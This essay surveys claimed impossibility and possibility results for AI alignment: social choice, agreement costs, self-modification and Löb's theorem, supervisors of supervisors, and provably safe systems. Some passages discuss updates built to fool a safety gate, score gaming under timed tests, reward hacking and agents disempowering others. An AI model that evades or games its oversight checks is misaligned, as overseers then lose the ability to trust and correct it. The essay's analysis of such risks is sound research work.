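Mishra concludes that any agent trained this way "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". But Sen's theorem shows only that conflicts can arise, not that every user will face one. It also assumes one outcome for everybody. A chatbot can swear with one user and not with another, so many private preferences don't conflict unless people care what the chatbot tells others, as parents often do. Mishra suggests building models that are narrowly aligned with particular groups. This reduces conflict within each group, but each group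 is still affected by what the other groups' models do.

### When one person's values conflict

Arrow's cycle arises only when people disagree. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they might be able to compare different people's preferences. He relies instead on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. These theorems show that even one person's convictions can conflict with each other. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four convictions, and the following populations show how they conflict. Welfare above zero means that a life is worth living.

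1. One million people have excellent lives, with a welfare of 100 each.
2. The same people have a welfare of 101, and a huge number of others exist with a welfare of 1. This is no worse than population 1, since it improves the original lives and adds only lives worth living.
3. The same number of people as in population 2 all have a welfare of 2. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good as population 2, because it is equal and most people are better off.
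4. Everyone in population 3 moves up to a welfare of 3. This is clearly better.

The remaining conviction is that some population of people with excellent lives, say population 1, is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. That would make population 1 at least as good as population 4, but the other three steps make population 4 better. A complete ranking must therefore violate at least one of the convictions.

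Eckersley argues that learning values from people won't fix this if the system still has to produce a complete ranking, since the people who teach it hold the same conflicting convictions. Some philosophers reject one of the convictions, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system while there is no consensus about it. His examples include healthcare, where a system that allocates doctors' time affects how long people live and whether they can have children.

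He recommends giving high-stakes systems uncertain objectives. One kind is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would determine it. The other kind assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four convictions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more. In a cycle of n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more.

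Unlike uncertainty about a badly written reward, this uncertainty doesn't shrink as the system learns what its designers want, because the designers themselves are undecided. When a system can't compare its options, it could ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a better option or do nothing. Eckersley accepts that none of these is ideal. In a hospital, for example, doing nothing may be the worst choice. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, whereas uncertain agents will do so only when others threaten a wide range of objectives.

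*On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites Arrow's theorem and Eckersley's work in discussing whether people can control AI. But a partial ranking is a coherent objective, and a system meets it perfectly if it never picks an option ranked below another available one. The population ethics theorems therefore support the claim that perfect alignment is impossible only for people who insist on a complete ranking that honours all their convictions.

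### The cost of reaching agreement

Even when agreement is possible, it may take too long. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a conversation between people and AI systems. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), calculates how long the conversation must be.

In his model there are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective is a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the world, such as how well a treatment would work for a patient. The agents start with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, with high probability, every pair of agents expects nearly the same score for every objective. If ε is the largest difference allowed, then in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange is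 at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of bits needed, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

The formula gives a much lower requirement for small groups. If we ignore the constant factor, ten agents who have to agree on 100 objectives to within one part in a thousand need about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, which is less than a small photograph. Eight billion people would need about 80 million terabytes for a single objective. The requirement also becomes very large if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every state of the world needs a separate one. The result, like Marklund and colleagues' estimate of how much designers would have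 to specify, is most alarming if human values have little structure to exploit.

The model also leaves out the disagreement in the town. Its agents share the same scoring function for each objective and differ only in what they know or believe, but Asha and Ben might know the same facts and still want different things. Agreement also doesn't guarantee alignment, since a group can agree on a score that is wrong.

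Nayebi proves that ideally rational agents can always reach agreement, and that the number of messages they need grows no faster than a fixed power of the quantities involved. One of these quantities, the number of possible states of the world for each objective (D), can be huge.

For agents with limited computing power, the time his method needs can grow exponentially with D. In one example, two agents start with the same beliefs, must agree on one objective to within half the scale, and must be hard to tell apart from perfectly rational agents. The formula then gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. That is an upper limit for one method, so a better method might be far quicker. He does prove that agents who learn about one another's beliefs only by sampling can need exponentially many samples to notice a sufficiently rare event. From this he concludes that reward hacking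 is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible states. But the proof doesn't cover a designer who identifies the rare event by reasoning and writes a rule for it.

Nayebi himself is cautiously optimistic. He recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives, concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, and using whatever structure a task has. In later work he proposes one such set of objectives for corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* describes a similar three-way conflict. It claims that no system trained on human feedback can at once closely represent diverse values, stay computationally manageable, and remain robust to attacks and unfamiliar conditions.

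### Advice that an attacker can read

Some people want things that a system should help prevent. Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues begin with a chatbot that refuses to help a user upset a colleague, but describes the same tactics to a user who claims to be the target. They ask whether a smarter system could find advice that helps only the honest user.

They model this as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules of the game but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI system without that limitation gives advice that both can read. Conitzer and colleagues prove that three conditions can't all hold:

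- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- The system gives the same advice to everyone, along with everything needed to understand it.

A small game shows why. Each night, a guard can watch one of two warehouses and a thief can raid one. The owner loses 3 if the first is raided while unwatched and 1 if the second is. The guard's best strategy is to watch the first warehouse with probability 3/4 each night, which limits the average loss to 0.75. The thief's best strategy is to raid the first with a probability q that makes the average loss the same whichever warehouse the guard watches, so 1 − q = 3q and q is 1/4. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones are worth using. The attacker can learn this from the defender's best strategy, then solve a set of linear equations to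 find how often to use each one.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can and can also solve such equations. It covers almost all games of this kind, except those with certain exact coincidences in the payoffs. It matters only for games in which the attacker couldn't have found his best strategy alone. Computer scientists believe such games exist, but nobody has proved it.

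The trade-off is limited, because a defender who follows the advice is guaranteed her best possible average result even against a perfect attacker. The guard in the example loses 0.75 a night on average, whatever the thief knows. But she can no longer profit from his mistakes, and people who never saw the advice now face a more skilful thief.

Choosing what to reveal can sometimes avoid the trade-off. In another of the paper's models, the AI system knows which of four equally likely situations the players are in. In two of them, only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two, only the attacker's does. Each side wins half the time if the system always reveals the situation, but the defender wins three quarters of the time if the system reveals it only when her choice matters. This doesn't work in some games, such as one where both players are searching for the same treasure,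 because any hint helps them equally.

When the players' interests aren't directly opposed, honest help can hurt the player it is meant to help. In one example, a system announces a defender's strength whenever this would deter an attack. The attacker learns to treat silence as a sign of weakness, which lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5.

Developers can avoid the theorem by finding out who is asking. Some already restrict their most capable models to approved organisations, and a chatbot can ask questions that a genuine victim could answer more easily than an attacker. But attackers can lie, and checking identities reduces users' privacy. Giving less precise advice would also avoid the theorem, but honest users would get less help. Conitzer and colleagues mention an earlier theorem by Wolf and colleagues (2023), which shows that attackers can elicit behaviours that a language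 model has even a low probability of producing.

No system, however capable, can be perfectly aligned with people who want public advice that is always ideal for defenders and never enough for attackers. But people may be content with the best balance available, and the theorem doesn't rule out a system that provides it.

### Misalignment or politics?

Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments and juries as much as to machines. The political scientist William Riker thought it made the idea of government by the will of the people incoherent, while his critics replied that nobody should expect a voting method to meet all of Arrow's conditions. The Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that societies make collective choices anyway because they have to. A civil servant who carries out a lawful decision isn't failing at the job just because a minority opposed it, and it would be odd to hold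 an AI system to a higher standard.

The most serious worries about AI don't depend on people disagreeing either. An essay in Persuasion argues that alignment is impossible, where alignment means only that AI systems care enough about people not to kill them. Practically everyone wants that, and when everyone prefers one outcome to another, any method of combining preferences that meets the weak Pareto condition ranks the preferred outcome higher.

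However, politics can make disagreement bearable in ways that an AI system may not. If the town builds the library, Ben can campaign against the council and vote for someone else next year. Users of a model that applies one compromise between values to millions of conversations have no such chance unless its developers provide one. When Mishra wrote in 2023, companies such as OpenAI didn't report how they combined their raters' judgements, so users couldn't tell which compromise the model applied.

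Whether Ben should call the system misaligned depends on who set its objective. If the council chose the library by a procedure he accepts, the system has done its job and he should complain to the council. If a company chose the procedure without telling anyone, his complaint is about the objective, and making the system follow that objective more closely would not resolve it.

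## Can a guarantee of alignment survive self-modification?

Even if people agree on an objective and can prove that a system meets it today, the guarantee may last only until the system's next update. Suppose somebody proves that a hospital's scheduling program never books two operations in the same theatre at the same time. If the program then rewrites its booking routine to run faster, the proof doesn't cover the new routine, because it was about the original code.

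### Gumbau Mezquita's dynamic theorem

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable map from the text of a program to the text of its successor. What the successor computes may depend only on what the original computes. He assumes that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe and that the map leaves it unsafe, but that the map turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these conditions, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the map preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

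The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the map preserves this program's status". This property is semantic. It is also non-trivial, because the program that never answers has it and the safe program that turns unsafe lacks it.

Even if we prove that a program is safe, we may not know whether it will still be safe after an update. Suppose, for example, that programs answer questions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on with whole numbers, and a program is safe if its answer to question 0 is even. Each update drops the first answer and moves the others down one place, so the new program answers question 0 as the old one answered question 1. Even if the old program is safe, its answer to question 1 could be anything. It might run some Turing machine T and answer 0 only if T stops. No algorithm can decide whether every Turing machine stops, so none can predict for every safe program whether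 its successor will be safe.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. This doesn't follow. Under the same update rule, a program that answers question n with 2n will answer 2n + 2 after one update, 2n + 4 after two, and so on. The program never stops changing, but its answer to question 0 goes 0, 2, 4, 6 and is always even, which proves that it stays safe for ever.

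His own example doesn't support the conclusion either. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the map deletes every answer except the one to input 0, so all successors are unsafe. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now can predict with certainty that its successor won't be. Only the present program's safety is undecidable in general, which Rice's theorem already covered.

Gumbau Mezquita also holds that nobody can repeat the check before the change. But because the map is computable, engineers can produce the successor's code and study it before anyone runs it. They then face the ordinary problem of verifying one particular program. He is right that a system that switches to its new version before the check finishes will act for a while without a certificate. Real learning systems add a difficulty that his model leaves out, because nobody can write down a system's successor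 today if its changes depend on data it will collect next year.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

One response is to have a second AI system check the first, a kind of approach researchers call scalable oversight. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any such supervisor faces a dilemma. If it is weaker than the system it checks, it sees only part of that system's behaviour, and the system can go wrong in the rest. If it is strong enough to represent everything the system might do, it must be Turing-complete, so he counts it as a general AI too. It will then modify itself, and because nobody can certify that it will remain a good supervisor, it needs a supervisor of its own. Adding more supervisors always leaves one at the top that nobody can certify.

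The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but Gumbau Mezquita gives no reason why it must. An ordinary programming-language interpreter can run any program without changing its own code.

A supervisor also doesn't have to be as clever as the system it checks. A proof checker only confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by the rules, which takes little ability even though finding the proof may take a great deal. Some proof checkers have a core of only a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to inspect. So a simple program that never changes could supervise a far more capable system, if that system had to prove each change safe before making it. The argument against weaker supervisors depends on the assumption that they judge a system by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, but a single proof can cover infinitely many.

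Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply to a system restricted to a fixed set of permitted changes, but he points out that such a system is less able to improve itself.

### Accepting only some changes

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a "gate", an automated procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed update and always reaches a verdict. They prove that every gate must either reject some genuine improvements or accept some updates that aren't improvements. The proof uses the same method as Pérez-Acle's programs for defeating checkers. It constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

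Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. Giving it the easier task of picking one improvement from a list of proposals that contains at least one doesn't help either, because a proposal can compute what the gate will pick and behave accordingly. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

A gate that tests each update for a limited time can avoid the trap, because the tricky update would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would run out of time. But the gate is reliable only for the score that the tests measure. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves ten tasks, all too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. The first update makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another. Its score rises to 1, although it now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, it scores 5 and solves only five tasks. Each update did raise the score, and none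 was designed to exploit the gate. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Another kind of gate classifies a proposed change by whether certain of its features resemble those of safe or unsafe changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how much progress such a gate allows. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves centered one standard deviation apart. If the gate is strict enough to accept only one unsafe change in a million, it will accept only about 87 safe changes in a million. A gate that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 in a million and no unsafe ones.

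The simplest proof of this kind relies on a safety margin. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and changing its parameters by one unit moves the path by at most 10 metres. Any change smaller than 0.2 units is then safe. Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepted 35 per cent of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, if his estimate of how quickly the model's behaviour can change was right. A change can use up some of the margin. If the robot's new path is only 1 metre from an obstacle, the next change must be smaller than 0.1 units, unless it keeps the parameters within 0.2 units of their original values.

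### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that relies on proof for every change it makes to itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which gives a numerical score for how well things are going.

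The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that switching to it now would lead to higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches to the new code, which can replace anything, including the proof searcher. Carrying on unchanged includes continuing to search, so the proof also has to show that it isn't worth waiting for something better.

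Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. For some environments and utility functions, it would never find a useful proof at all. He isn't troubled by this, because people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. (They could try it and see, but that would not give them a guarantee.)

Moser and colleagues prove that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Showing that an update is better than the current program may require showing that the current program fails by running forever, which a formal system can't always prove. The machine may still find infinitely many other improvements.

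The guarantee also depends on the utility function and axioms that people give the machine. If the utility function is a poor proxy for what they want, the machine will make changes that provably serve the proxy. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine's proofs may be worthless. Schmidhuber explains how to write axioms for a computer chip, but nobody has comparable axioms for a hospital, let alone for what patients want.

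### Löb's theorem

A machine that changes itself only when it has a proof also has to decide whether to trust its successor's proofs. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let F be a formal system of the kind that Gödel's theorem covers, and let S be any sentence in its language. Löb proved that

if F proves "if F proves S, then S is true", then F proves S.

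According to Löb's theorem, the system F can prove "if F proves S, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove. So F can't prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy, though we might expect a reliable system to be able to.

One derivation uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves S, then S is true".
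2. Let K be F with the extra axiom "S is false". K proves that F does not prove S, because otherwise S would be true.
3. If F doesn't prove S, then adding "S is false" to F causes no contradiction. K can follow this reasoning, so K proves that K is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, K must be inconsistent. Adding "S is false" to F therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that F proves S.

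*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to an agent that acts only when it can prove in F that the act is safe. The agent is deciding whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It could try to argue that the successor will do something only if F proves it safe, that whatever F proves safe is safe, and that the successor's acts will therefore be safe. But the second step requires F to prove that its own safety proofs are correct. By Löb's theorem, F can do so only for acts that it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to approve all the successor's possible acts in advance, although the reason for building a more capable successor is that it will think of things the agent hasn't.

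Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It affects even an agent whose only goal is to keep running, because its future version is also a successor whose proofs it must trust. A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when it evaluates code that will go on rewriting itself, since that code's value depends on whether its later proofs are correct.

The obstacle limits what the agent can prove, not how safe its successors are. If everything F proves is true, every successor that follows the rule is safe, and so are all of its successors. A person who believes F is reliable can see this, even though an agent reasoning inside F can't prove it. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't support the existence claim.

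The obstacle also disappears if the successor's safety doesn't depend on its proofs. Suppose the rule is never to open a safe, and every instruction the successor issues passes through a filter that blocks OPEN and that the successor can't change. The agent can then prove from the filter alone that the rule will hold, however the successor reasons. But like the judges that Melo and colleagues propose, a filter works only for rules it can check.

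### Ways round the obstacle

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from trusting a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system. Let F₁ be F plus axioms stating that whatever F proves is true, let F₂ extend F₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in F₁₀₀ can trust a successor that reasons in F₉₉, which can trust one that reasons in F₉₈. The hundredth successor reasons in F, and its own successor would need a still weaker system.

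This is an awkward way to build an agent that is supposed to improve, but the countdown may matter less in practice than it seems to. A description of F₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ is hardly longer than one of F₁₀₀, so a machine that will modify itself at most a billion times could start at F₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. The people who build it would have to accept that system without a proof from a stronger one. But if they believe that F proves only true statements, they have the same reason to believe it of F₁, F₂ and all the rest.

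Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the countdown, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) describes a later result in which certain agents that rely on proofs can approve similar successors, without being blocked by Löb's theorem, if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. He shows that this works in environments represented by causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, if the graphs have a specific structure. A real agent would first have to establish that its surroundings have this structure.

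An agent that reasons with probabilities may not need to prove that its successor is always right. It might only need to believe that the successor will be right 99 per cent of the time, just as people trust a doctor without proof that she never makes mistakes. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this sort for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received any evidence.

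Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which is unrealistic for an agent that is still searching for proofs. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It sets these probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm has a kind of self-trust, in that its current probability for a statement is about 90 per cent or more on the condition that its later probability will be above 90 per cent.

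This is close to what Löb's theorem rules out for proofs, but the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also concerns what an agent believes, and an agent can trust its successor's beliefs while being wrong about what its successor will do.

Probabilistic trust does not provide certainty either. If each of 1,000 updates independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent. The risk from each update has to keep shrinking for the overall chance of failure to stay small over an unlimited number of updates. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with each update, the total never exceeds 1 in 500. An agent could achieve this only if its methods of checking improved as fast as it changed.

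### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that no self-sustaining machine population can remain safe for humans, however carefully people design its goals. Their argument concerns natural selection rather than proofs, and Ellen calls the process "substrate-needs convergence". They start from an unusual definition of general AI, as machinery that can maintain itself and produce its own replacement parts.

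1. Parts wear out and the machinery replaces them. Over time its hardware and code vary.
2. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply. These variants become more common, whether or not anything intends this.
3. Machines need different conditions from people. Computer hardware doesn't need breathable air, for example, and making it involves temperatures that would kill a human.
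4. The machinery can't detect and correct all the side effects of its parts. Monitoring one part takes several others, which have side effects of their own. Correction also removes only the harmful variants that it detects, so the ones that escape detection spread.
5. The environment therefore shifts towards what the machines need, until humans can no longer survive in it.

Ellen writes that general AI would "necessarily" cause human extinction, and compares safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years.

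If the argument is right, it supports a version of the existence claim, that no self-sustaining AI stays aligned for ever. It doesn't apply to a highly capable system that runs in a data centre and depends on people for repairs and spare parts. It also isn't a theorem, because its premises are claims about how quickly parts vary, how strongly selection acts on them and how well machines can correct errors, which depend on physics and engineering.

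Selection needs variations that pass from one generation to the next, but computers can copy code almost perfectly. If a machine checks each copy against a 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of getting through. A critic who debated the argument with Ellen online similarly suggested that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error correction to avoid practically all corruption. Ellen replied that error-correcting codes work only where errors are clearly defined. A checksum can show that code has changed, but not whether running unchanged code is slowly poisoning a river, or whether something the system has deliberately learned will turn out to be harmful.

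The critic's main objection was that an aligned AI in a dominant position would notice this danger and, because it wanted humans to survive, would keep the environment suitable for them instead of leaving the outcome to selection. Ellen answered that this assumes an ability the AI can't have, because no system can model all the effects of its own parts on a more complicated world. He thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed otherwise.

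But a system such as a thermostat can control a result without tracking everything that affects it. Ellen accepts that machines can regulate temperature and pressure locally, but says that people also depend on countless other conditions. Even if they do, the AI only has to detect when one of those conditions is moving out of the range that people need, and correct it in time.

Ellen himself asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. That is a question of degree, and neither he nor his critic measured either quantity. Living bodies show that selection among parts can be held back for a long time without being eliminated. A human body keeps trillions of cells working together for decades, although any cell that divided faster would leave more descendants. This sometimes fails, causing cancer. Whether machines could hold back such selection better and for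 longer depends on how they are built.

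## Could a capable, fully aligned system exist?

An impossibility proof can be flawed even if its conclusion is true, so people who think a capable, perfectly aligned system could exist need more than rebuttals. The shortest argument that one could exist starts from the definition of a computable function.

### A program for the right behaviour

Suppose that for every series of observations a system might make, at least one response would satisfy the intended objective. A function that picks such a response for each series then describes perfectly aligned behaviour. If the function is computable, then by definition some program computes it. That program is perfectly aligned, and if people want it to do difficult things, such as designing drugs, it is also highly capable.

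A machine that runs for a limited time can receive only finitely many different inputs. Every function with finitely many inputs is computable, since a program can store the answers in a table, even if they follow no rule and nobody knows them. So a program could give the aligned response to every input the machine can receive, even though nobody has written a computable specification of human values and there may not be one.

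Such a table exists only in the mathematical sense. Even a table for messages of 125 characters, at eight bits per character, would have about 10³⁰¹ entries. A physical system would need a far shorter program that also answers in time, and the argument gives no reason to think one exists. The argument is still a fair reply to the proofs from computability theory, which also ignore limits on memory and time.

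The assumption that a right response always exists can also fail. Suppose two patients have identical records, but one will die without a certain drug and the other has an undetected allergy that makes the drug fatal. A program given only the records has no way to treat them differently. If people want it to save every patient who could be saved, it has no right response, though it would have one if they wanted the best decision on the available evidence.

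### Faster copies of good people

A commenter under the LessWrong post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* made the more physical argument that someone could create an aligned superintelligence by simulating the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times human speed. The simulated people would do 27 years of thinking in a day. Nobody can yet simulate a human brain. A few scientists, such as Roger Penrose, think that brains do things no program can, but nobody has proved that a faithful copy is impossible.

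Another commenter pointed out that you are already an intelligent arrangement of matter that wants what you want. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence and a given person's values can't go together. But it doesn't show that perfect alignment is possible, because people don't always do what they want, as when someone who has decided to quit smoking lights a cigarette.

Speed also multiplies errors. A person who makes one serious mistake a year would make about 27 a day at 10,000 times the speed. After one calendar year, the simulated person would have 10,000 years of experience, and nobody knows what that would do to a human character. The user jeffs, who wrote the post, suspected that greater power would bring new temptations, so a simulation that behaved well at one speed might not at a higher one.

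The operators could limit such changes by restarting the simulation from the original copy after each simulated week, or about once a minute in real time. But the restarted person would know only what earlier copies had written down, and would still have the original's faults. Another objection in the comments was that silicon hardware differs too much from living tissue for the comparison to work. A faithful copy would by definition behave like the original, so this objection is a doubt about whether faithful copies are possible. If they are, the argument makes it plausible that a very capable and roughly aligned system could exist.

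### What engineers proved about seL4

Engineers have already built some software that meets a precise specification without exception. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which does as little as possible and leaves jobs such as running most devices to ordinary programs.

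Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the original proof. The kernel had 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives instructions directly to the processor. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

1. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
2. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
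3. The C code is the version that runs.

Klein and colleagues proved that the C code can do only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one allows. For a broad class of properties, a proof about the abstract specification therefore also applies to the C code. People guided the proof, which took about 20 person-years, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked each step.

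About 80 per cent of the properties the team proved concern invariants, which are facts that every operation has to preserve. For example, the kernel keeps lists in which each item points to the next and previous ones, and the proof has to show that these pointers still match after every operation, even those that don't involve the list. The team made this manageable by designing the kernel to run on a single processor with interruptions mostly switched off, but nobody designs a neural network's parameters to make such proofs manageable.

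Later proofs cover security, and for some versions of the kernel they extend to the machine code. They show that one program can't change another's data without permission, whatever the first program is. So the proofs hold even when seL4 runs code that nobody has checked, and nobody has to predict what that code will do.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a violation of the specification in its kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code, while people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Independent researchers had a similar result with CompCert, a verified program that translates C into machine code. They used about six years of processor time to look for cases in which its 2011 development version produced wrong code, and found none.

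### What the proof takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the ways in which things could still go wrong. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct (in the version for ARM processors) and leaves out some 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof of confidentiality doesn't cover leaks through timing, where a program learns a secret from how long an operation takes. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, the guarantee no longer applies.

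Engineers could remove some of these assumptions by proving more, as they already have for the program that translates the C code. But they can't remove all of them, because a proof is about a mathematical model, and someone has to check by other means that the model fits the machine. The certification claim is therefore true of every physical system, even a pocket calculator, if "establish" means to prove with no assumptions about the world.

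A kernel can also meet its specification and still not do what users expected, so the seL4 team tests whether the specification itself is right. Writing down what a kernel should do is hard but possible. To verify a hospital's AI system the same way, engineers would need a comparable description of what patients want and how the system's actions affect them.

### Provably safe AI

Two proposals address that challenge. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful computers to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification. An AI system can write both the program and the proof, but people control the proof checker. No system, however intelligent, can get a correct checker to accept a proof of a false statement.

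In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, hardware would enforce the rules. If a terrorist group asked an AI system to design a virus, the design software would reject the request, the computer chips would block unapproved software, and the machine that makes DNA would reject any order without a proof of safety. They expect that most approved programs would not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, which other AI tools would translate into ordinary code.

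Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to controllable AGI. They use Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorems), according to which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

An idealised machine can be safe even if a given formal system can't prove that it is. For example, a program might never stop, although the formal system can't prove this. The completeness theorem then provides a model of the system's axioms in which the program does stop, but only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary whole number, so no attacker could wait for it to happen. For a finite computer, an exhaustive search of its states would prove any true safety property, but the search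 might take far too long. A finite system can therefore also be safe without anyone ever finding a proof.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader programme with three components.

| Component | What it is for | A weak version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicting the effects of what the system does | A learned simulator that nobody can interpret | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
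| Safety specification | Defining which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Showing that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Translating a program from one language to another is one of their easier examples. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one, but without certain security flaws, and the world model describes the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Medical diagnosis is much harder because the world model has to include the human body.

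Perfect alignment would require the most ambitious specification in the table. Dalrymple and colleagues don't depend on anyone writing it, and they accept guarantees that harm is unlikely. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of error is one in a million per step, the chance of making no errors is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps, but only 37 per cent over a million. One proposal is therefore to approve a system for a limited time and monitor whether the world model's predictions come true. If they don't, a simpler backup would take over, because just switching off a controller can be unsafe, for example in a moving car.

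### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He argues that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and that a provably safe design would probably need an impossible amount of computing power. On physics, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely reliable within certain limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits.

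Modeling complex systems is a bigger difficulty than the physics. Andrew Dickson objected on LessWrong in 2024 that most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

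They answer that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every way the system could cause harm.

For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list everything people might do and the verifier prove safety in each case. This works for a lift, which can stay safe whichever buttons people press. It works less well for a chatbot, because someone might use almost any advice to do harm. If the model includes everything people could do, the verifier can approve hardly any advice, but if the model leaves some behaviour out, the proof doesn't apply when somebody behaves that way.

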